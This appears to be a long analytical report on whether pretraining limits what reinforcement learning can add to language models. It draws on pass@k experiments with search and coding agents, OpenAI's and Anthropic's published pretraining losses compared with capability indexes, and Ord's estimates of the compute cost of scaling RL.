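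Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions with either RL or supervised fine-tuning on expert examples. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. The two kinds of search question allowed up to five rounds of search.

| 100 test problems of each kind | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
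| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, RL gained five questions and lost one. This is weak evidence for Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that RL expands what an agent can do. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Fine-tuning also gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although the training included no mathematics, so changes of this size can occur without relevant practice. The RL-trained agent was slightly less accurate on a single attempt at the dependent searches, at 33.5% against 36.3%.

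Zhai and colleagues' explanation also sounds more like sharpening than expansion. They argue that RL shifted probability towards strategies the model already had, mostly by improving how it used the paragraphs it found. Both the starting model and the RL-trained one stopped benefiting from extra rounds after the second, so RL hadn't taught the agent to search for longer.

The comparison between the two training methods is more convincing. The RL-trained agent solved nine dependent questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, while the fine-tuned agent solved only one that the RL-trained agent missed, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Over 64 attempts at a question, the RL-trained agent tried about 45 different search sequences, compared with about 15 for the fine-tuned agent. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where fine-tuning preserved coverage better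 than RL. Zhai's fine-tuning data may explain the difference, since the team built its examples from a single annotated solution to each question.

### Software agents that finish the job

Running many attempts per task is much harder in software engineering, where a single rollout can take more than an hour, so researchers tend to report results for only a few.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) ran one of the more informative experiments. They started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion weights and was already a capable coding agent, and trained it by RL on 1,700 tasks written by experts. They work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this kind. The run generated about 14,000 rollouts, roughly what Microsoft AI's run produced every 20 minutes. The reward was the share of new requirements that the agent's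 code met, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in existing software | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding new features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Longer, harder command-line work | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

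Before training, the agent's failures were consistent with small errors adding up over a long task. In the median failed attempt at a DeepSWE task, its code passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task, it wrote nearly everything correctly but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. If an agent has a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements, it has a 54% chance of meeting all of them. With a 99% chance on each, it has an 82% chance of meeting them all.

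After RL, the agent was more careful about checking its work. One task required a program to decompress files, but the environment had no compressed files to test it on, so the trained agent first wrote a compressor to make some. The median number of steps it took on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the knowledge it needed. They based this on tasks that the agent solved only after training, so it may not describe the training's effects in general.

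These scores are for single attempts, so they can't show whether RL expanded coverage. The starting model failed all 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, but a model with an average success rate of 3% would still fail all of them about 13% of the time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) tested each task four times. After RL on code repair, average accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and pass@4 rose from 55.2% to 57.4%. Both also rose by about a point in a different agent setup. RL therefore improved accuracy here without reducing coverage, although four attempts are too few to reveal the kind of crossover Yue and colleagues observed.

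### Had the model already learned to be an agent?

Agentic RL may get credit for skills that models learned earlier. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that AI companies save records of agents' runs and use them in later stages of training, including midtraining. In 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, estimates that midtraining on synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to the performance it reaches after RL.

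Published results for smaller agents also suggest that much of their performance comes from the stages before RL. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a search agent that scored 39.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after supervised fine-tuning, and RL added only 2.7 points. On SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-Master* (2026) lists a 32-billion-weight model that reached 56.1% with midtraining and fine-tuning but no RL. Its own model of the same size reached 61.4% with fine-tuning and RL. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5 and ran in different agent software, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide to what RL contributes.

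However, midtraining a model on records of earlier agents doesn't by itself support the hard ceiling, because those agents may have learned a skill through RL that midtraining then passed on. A company could repeat this cycle, with each generation starting from what the last one learned. The skill would then appear to be part of the base model, and comparing that model before and after RL wouldn't show that the skill came from earlier RL.

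Base models are also difficult to test as agents. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. A base model may fail because it doesn't use the scaffold's format, even if it could solve the problem. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 9.0% on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold. The SWE-Master model that reached 61.4% started from the same model but ran in a different scaffold, so the 52-point difference combines the effects of fine-tuning, RL and the scaffold.

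Fine-tuning a base model on a few examples would teach it the format, but might also teach it some of the skill. Many researchers avoid this problem by starting from a model that can already follow instructions, as Zhai's and Mehta's teams did. Their results show what more RL adds to a finished model, but not how much of that model's ability came from pretraining. Scores can also differ on nominally identical tests. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 31.0% on DeepSWE's public leaderboard but 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it in the same scaffold.

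### From training environments to real work

Developers have to build each environment for agentic RL, so it would be a very expensive way past the ceiling if it only taught a model to handle its training environments. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a mock website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Coding tasks are easier to produce in bulk. One automated project started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and kept 21,336 tasks that it could verify by running tests.

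Agents can also generate their own tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an agent that received only working copies of software projects and had to find its own problems and ways to check its solutions. It improved steadily on two software benchmarks and outperformed an agent trained on the same projects with ready-made problem descriptions and tests. The agent gets information by running the software, which can reveal things about a codebase that no training text contains.

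There is some evidence that the resulting skills transfer. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the agent improved in two scaffolds it had never used in training and on projects much longer than any it had trained on. They also cite earlier work by their group in which RL on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. In *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, Gao (2026) reports that a search agent did better with a summarising tool it hadn't trained with, though the researchers also combined its answers from 16 attempts, which probably helped too.

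All of these tests have answers that can be checked by a computer or against a reference solution. Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models and now leads model development at Cursor, argues that RL doesn't generalise beyond its training distribution, according to Web Directions' summary of the interview *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. Millidge is more optimistic. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says RL already generalises to some extent in practice, so he thinks it unlikely that AI will excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or environment but never carry that ability over to real work. OpenAI's Yann Dubois says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that around December 2025 models became reliable enough to do a significant portion of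 the company's work.

METR's latest evaluation, which included tasks relevant to automating AI research, found a clear difference between how models perform on checkable work and on work that requires judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models continued to improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*), but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This could mean that pretraining hasn't given models good judgment, which better pretraining would address. It could equally mean that developers lack a reliable way to reward good judgment, which better graders would address.

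*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Agents may still carry over much of what they learn to real work despite this gap, because compounding magnifies losses of reliability just as it magnifies gains. An agent that makes a lasting mistake in 0.1% of steps on a benchmark and 3.3% of steps in an unfamiliar codebase would show a 33-fold difference in task length, even though it would still get nearly 97% of the steps in that codebase right.

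## Have frontier models improved without better pretraining?

Outsiders can't run controlled training experiments on frontier models, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that can serve as a rough substitute for them. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years, while its finished models became far more capable. If its base models really did not improve over that period, the gains must have come from later training or from how the models were run.

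### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published the base-model losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it was below 0.8 by late 2026. After GPT-4, the loss barely fell until GPT-5.3, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of about 0.876. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

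The differences between these numbers look tiny, but the loss is a logarithm, and it applies to every token. At a loss of 0.91, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. The equivalent for GPT-3.5 is 37%, and for a model with a loss of 0.76 it is 47%. Small differences per token multiply over a longer passage. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the exact text of a typical 100-token passage about 3 million times more probable, whereas a fall of 0.002 makes it only 22% more probable. (A program can be correct without matching any particular text, so these factors don't translate directly into success rates.)

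The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at the start of the flat stretch, may be unreliable because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between the two models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens. Each token would carry slightly more information, so a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.938 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.034, which is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. So GPT-4o's base could be noticeably better than GPT-4's even though their published losses are close. Comparisons among the later models don't have this problem, as long as they use the same tokenizer.

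Better pretraining can also leave the loss unchanged if a developer uses it to make models cheaper. If a company learns to reach a loss of 0.90 with half as many weights, a chart of its loss over time will look flat despite the progress. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would reveal this progress.

### One loss, very different scores

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with AECI, Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. It is a counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

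| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Trained to reason at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. GPT-4.5's base model has a lower loss than o3's, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower. A limit based on loss alone would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, an argument 凤凰网 attributes to Kaplan.

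The table also contains evidence that pretraining matters. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had training in long reasoning. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with that training, which would have shown whether the gains from pretraining and reasoning training add together. The closest substitute is GPT-5.5, a reasoning model that Mowshowitz says has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, but it also benefited from newer training methods.

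Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Most of that rise came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports Kaplan's general conclusion that large-scale RL greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss.

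RL can't change a base model's loss, so the figures show that OpenAI and Anthropic made large gains without first improving the base model, at least as far as this measure can detect.

### Did OpenAI reuse the same base?

The comparison is strongest if the models were trained from the same base. Two different base models can have the same loss on OpenAI's code and still differ in mathematics, scientific knowledge or anything else the test set doesn't cover. Training one base in two ways eliminates all of these differences.

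Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on a single base model. But in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasting group AI Futures infers from public information that OpenAI used the name "o3" for two models. It thinks the version previewed in December 2024 was, like o1, a post-trained version of GPT-4o, and that the version released in April 2025 started from GPT-4.1, a newer and cheaper model.

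The published losses are compatible with this account. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as they would if they shared a base, while o3's is lower by 0.002. But rounding or a little extra training could also explain a difference that small. The safest comparison is therefore between GPT-4o and o1, which share a base on both accounts. The gain between them is 15.5 points, which is better evidence than the widely quoted 22.

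### How much of the gain came from RL?

Even with a shared base, o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than RL. OpenAI may have added midtraining on mathematics, code and worked reasoning, which could greatly improve reasoning while barely affecting the loss on ordinary code. If Millidge's estimate for midtraining applied here, RL would account for only a small part of the gain. It isn't clear whether OpenAI measured its losses before or after any midtraining.

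The reasoning models also do more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within the same few months, developers increased the computing power used to run models, put more RL into post-training, and began to release models that write out their reasoning. According to AI Futures, the December version of o3 used 100 times as much computing power as the April version on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and was too expensive to sell.

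Longer thinking can't fully explain the gains without RL, because a model has to be able to use the extra tokens, as R1 did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. RL and longer thinking worked together, and dividing the credit between them may not be very meaningful. Neither required a base model with a lower loss, which matters more to whether pretraining sets a ceiling.

One of Epoch AI's four measures of capability, based on WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A single straight line fits the results from before and after reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on work under such tight constraints. If that's right, the gains developers made without a better base model depended partly on which tasks they chose to train on, as Ord expected because each reward carries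 little information.

### Two accelerations at different companies

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024 onwards, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading companies began to focus on RL. Growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's loss was flat throughout, so better base models can't easily explain the company's part in the acceleration.

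In a 2026 post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately. The overall acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no acceleration that year, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger suggests that each company's progress sped up when it started large-scale RL for reasoning.

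Two accelerations at different times are more informative than one, because Anthropic acts as a comparison group in 2024. If an industry-wide change, such as better chips or a new set of benchmarks, had caused OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic's progress should have accelerated then too. Many people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI development, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were much weaker. A single cause for both would be simpler, but it may not be the right explanation, and the data for each company are sparse and noisy.

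Anthropic's record is also weaker evidence than OpenAI's that models improved without better pretraining. METR's researchers note that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, as Techkoll reports, so better pretraining may have contributed to Anthropic's progress in 2025. The three Sonnet models isolate the effect of later training better than Anthropic's record as a whole.

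Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable. For a time, OpenAI improved its products while its loss stayed almost constant, and Anthropic improved its own while its loss fell. Both stayed near the frontier, which suggests that a developer can, within some range, make up for slow progress in one stage of training with faster progress in another.

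### Pretraining starts to improve again

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found that they fit best when joined at February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, so the result doesn't depend on it.

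The slow rate slightly overstates how fast the loss fell in the flat years, because most of the early decline happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by only about 0.008, or 0.004 a year.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that requires no new breakthrough. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used computing power that had grown much faster than its pretraining runs. The commenter estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run of three or four months.

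The commenter calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the timing well and makes the flat years more useful as a natural experiment, because OpenAI was apparently trying to improve its base models and made progress through RL while those attempts failed. If it had stopped improving them because they no longer affected its products, we could learn little from the flat loss about what a better base could add. The hypothesis also implies that the rapid decline may be temporary, since a backlog of research can be used only once.

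Pachocki does think the lower loss matters, and he links a model with a loss of about 0.76 to OpenAI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics. gw guesses from the labels on Pachocki's chart that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was either GPT-6.2 or an internal model with the same pretraining. According to Lorica, Pachocki also expects a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI.

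This is the best evidence in the series that the base matters, but OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison in which a model with a loss of 0.90 received the same RL and computing power. RL, longer thinking and the use of many agents also kept improving through 2026, and any of these might have produced some of the mathematics on an older base.

### Why didn't the capability indexes speed up too?

The loss fell faster in 2026, so if a lower loss makes models more capable, overall capability should have accelerated too. But ECI and METR's own capability index (MCI) both continued on their previous trends. In 2024, capability had sped up even though OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

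In a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in the quality of their base and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Both indexes let models write at length, so a model that uses its tokens better can score higher with hardly any change in its base. The balance between base quality and token use has shifted over time among OpenAI's models, which Kinniment and colleagues offer as a possible explanation for why loss and capability stopped moving together.

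A simple equation makes the implications clearer. Let $C$ be a model's index score, $L$ its pretraining loss and $E$ its skill at using output tokens. If the two contributions add up, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a\left(-\frac{dL}{dt}\right) + b\,\frac{dE}{dt}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. In the flat years the first term was close to zero, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from the second. In 2026 the first term became about seven times as large. The total could stay on trend only if $a$ is small, if progress in $E$ slowed down at about the same time, or if the indexes missed something.

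We can estimate $a$ roughly from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Their losses differ by 0.028 and their AECI scores by 10 points, or about 357 points per unit of loss. At that rate, the decline of 0.156 a year since February 2026 would add 56 points a year, compared with 8 points a year before. The extra 48 points a year would be obvious, since it is more than twice the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3.

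So either the estimate is far too high for the newer models, or something offset the gain. GPT-4.5 probably makes the effect of code loss look larger than it is, because a larger model also stores more facts, which many benchmarks reward. If $a$ were a tenth as large, the acceleration would add about 5 points a year, which would be easy to miss in noisy data covering less than a year.

The use of a single code dataset supports the same conclusion. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI increased the share of code, its models would get better at predicting code without necessarily improving at everything else. The loss on the code dataset would fall quickly, while an index of many kinds of benchmarks would change much less.

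Toby Ord suggests that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out data. In a small dataset, a few files can strongly affect the measured loss. If newer pretraining data contain text that closely resembles those files, the measured loss will fall by more than the model's loss on code in general.

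Anthropic's loss, on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which is some evidence that the faster fall is not purely an artefact. METR finds the change less distinct than OpenAI's, however. The last three models on Anthropic's curve are unreleased and date from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The November model therefore has both a better base and higher capability, although it presumably had newer RL as well.

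The indexes could also have missed an acceleration. The title of METR's November evaluation describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and a benchmark that models have nearly solved can't show further acceleration. An index that tracks the industry's best model may also miss a change at one company. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic had replaced OpenAI at the frontier by then, so faster progress at OpenAI might not immediately change the overall trend.

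The remaining possibility, a slowdown in $E$, would matter most for the ceiling. If RL was yielding less and less on bases with a loss near 0.90, and better bases arrived just in time to sustain the overall trend, that would look much like a soft ceiling. But OpenAI could also have moved researchers and compute from RL to pretraining, which would slow $E$ without any ceiling. No published figures distinguish between these explanations.

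### How much room was there above GPT-4?

The flat years show that pretraining was not yet limiting models at GPT-4's level of loss. Even if the change of tokenizer hides a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the same argument applies from GPT-4o onwards. A base of GPT-4o's quality can support a score at least 15 points above GPT-4o's 127, and probably 22 points above.

These gains don't show how high the ceiling was, because OpenAI could have made all of them by training models to solve reliably what GPT-4o's base could already solve with enough attempts. Testing this would require sampling the shared base many times on problems that o1 solves reliably, as Yue and colleagues did with much smaller models. OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

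We can't use the loss to tell how high the ceiling is either, because there is no accepted way to convert loss into abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasting what RL will add is a different problem, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 indicates how large the error can be.

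The figures provide very little evidence about factual knowledge, because a test of how well a model predicts OpenAI's code doesn't measure whether it knows more birthplaces or museum opening years.

A soft ceiling fits the record, but so do more optimistic views. If there is a soft ceiling, gains should continue but take increasing amounts of compute, and SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic did put far more of their computing power into post-training. But we would also expect steep growth in post-training compute if RL simply worked well and the companies wanted more of it. Both companies have now published the quality of their base models, but testing for a soft ceiling would also require knowing how much RL each model received, which they have not published.

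## Would slower pretraining growth cap reasoning models?

OpenAI made large gains while its pretraining stayed flat, which shows that a developer can do so without a better base model. But RL was then such a small part of the total cost of training a model that OpenAI could multiply its RL compute many times over and barely change that total. If a developer's pretraining stopped growing today, each further increase in RL would raise the total cost substantially, so its progress might slow even if RL worked as well as before.

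### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied training compute by about 100 with each new GPT generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably OpenAI's first attempt at a GPT-5. It had a very large pretraining run but no training in long reasoning, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Two months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released o3, which was more capable despite its weaker base model.

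GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, at a small fraction of the cost. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new methods could match its performance with the same $2 million of post-training on a base model that cost only $20 million.

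OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and perhaps the training data, and that Anthropic's lead in coding put it under pressure to release something soon. Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Keeping to the old trend would have required a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, occupying roughly half of those chips for three months.

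The pause in pretraining therefore reflected what was cheapest in 2025 and doesn't show that larger runs had stopped working. Epoch AI expected the pause to be short because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pretraining.

### When RL stops being cheap

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), turns this point into an argument for a cap. If RL uses a fraction $r$ of the compute used for pretraining, multiplying RL by ten multiplies the total by

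$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

The first two steps in the table together increase RL compute a hundredfold and roughly double total compute. The last two also increase RL compute a hundredfold, but they multiply the total by about 50.

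Developers went through the cheap steps quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would take RL from 1% of pretraining to parity in eight months. Ord points out that a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested RL had already caught up with pretraining there. SemiAnalysis's estimates for late 2026 give post-training about eight times as much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power as pretraining. At that ratio, another tenfold increase in post-training would multiply the total for both stages by nine. (These shares cover whole companies, so they are only a rough guide to how the compute for any one model divides.)

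Once RL accounts for most of the training compute, the compute used for RL can't grow much faster than a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so growth in the stock may slow.

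| Growth in RL compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months, as in 2025 | 4 months |
| 5 times a year | 17 months |
| 3.3 times a year | 23 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 30 months |

Even if RL compute grew as fast as frontier training compute has since 2020, each tenfold increase would take about four times as long as it did in 2025. A developer could increase RL compute faster for a while by moving chips from other uses, but only once.

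### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

How much this matters depends on what a tenfold increase in RL achieves. Ord estimates this from charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. The charts for o1 show its AIME score rising with the compute used for RL and, separately, with the compute used to answer each question (inference). A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

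Each tenfold increase in inference therefore added about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL added about half as many. Ord concludes that a rise from 20% to 80%, which takes 100 times more inference, would take 10,000 times more RL.

A later OpenAI chart supports the estimate. The chart covers a 10,000-fold increase in RL, first for o1 and then for o3, during which the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on software tasks and graduate-level science questions.

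Ord thinks RL's main contribution was to let models benefit from much longer reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than Claude 3.6 Sonnet when both wrote answers of the same length, but it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement came from that longer reasoning. Unlike a training run, the extra reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model.

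Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, so matching one GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute. Ord calculates that to do this starting from Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then run them on five years of the world's electricity production.

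In November 2025, Ord expected that scaling up RL another 10-fold or 100-fold would produce perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected that RL could no longer be scaled up cheaply.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read slopes from a handful of points on charts whose compute figures OpenAI had removed. Ord partly answers the objection about missing figures, because a later version of the o1 charts labels the relative amounts of compute. But the estimate is still fragile, because the slope determines an exponent, so a small change in slope greatly changes the compute required. OpenAI's o1 chart shows a gain of about 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Taken literally, that implies a 4,300-fold increase to get from 20% to 80%, while the o3 chart implies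 about 7,400-fold.

A better training method could make a much larger difference. Epoch AI cites a study in which an improved method gained more than twice as many points as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope doubled, a gain that now takes 10,000 times more RL compute would take 100 times more, and RL would be as productive as inference. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the advantage may not carry over. Epoch AI still thinks RL has probably become more efficient since those models, largely through better and more varied tasks. Its reason is that OpenAI had little incentive to economise while RL was a small part of its costs.

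Ord's comparisons between models are weaker evidence than the training curves. If the released version of o3 started from a newer base than o1, as AI Futures infers, some of its token savings came from pretraining. OpenAI also hasn't said that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, and Ord only notes that GPT-5's results would fit that pattern. The conversion to pretraining is even less certain, because one of the two studies it relies on was about board games.

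Ord's estimate has a more basic limitation, because the charts cover tests on which the models already had some success. Epoch AI agrees that adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding RL compute for such tasks, but says RL has also made models capable of tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. RL's effect on those tasks can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference, so Ord's estimate is more useful for sharpening than for gains that would take a model beyond what its base model could do.

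Progress hasn't slowed since Ord wrote. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on ECI in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models also improved much faster in 2026, so this is a poor test of Ord's prediction, which was about what RL could do without such improvement.

### Can training absorb the cost of longer reasoning?

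If RL works mainly by letting models reason for longer, what users are willing to pay could also impose a cap. Epoch AI responds that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that prices generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

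More recent figures support this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research finding that AI prices at constant performance have fallen faster than those of any other transformative technology. Hardware accounts for some of the decline. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth in inference capacity also helps RL, because producing rollouts is inference. At 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the number of rollouts would take about 18 months, compared with 29 months at 2.6-fold.

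Falling prices alone don't raise the best performance a company can achieve. A stronger reply to Ord is that developers can train the gains from longer reasoning back into the model. A developer lets a model reason at length about hard problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains the model to reach them with less reasoning. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and the next round starts from a better model. AI companies already reuse records of their agents' runs in this way.

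However, this loop helps less than it seems to. RL already rewards a model for successful long attempts, so Ord's curves should include part of the benefit. The loop also needs a reliable check, which many kinds of work lack. And some tasks require many steps. The amount a model can work out before it writes each token has been rising quickly, but Epoch AI notes that RL doesn't seem to increase it and thinks the rise may partly require larger models. If so, a developer whose base model stopped improving could still teach it to reason more efficiently, but each token of reasoning would achieve less than a rival's.

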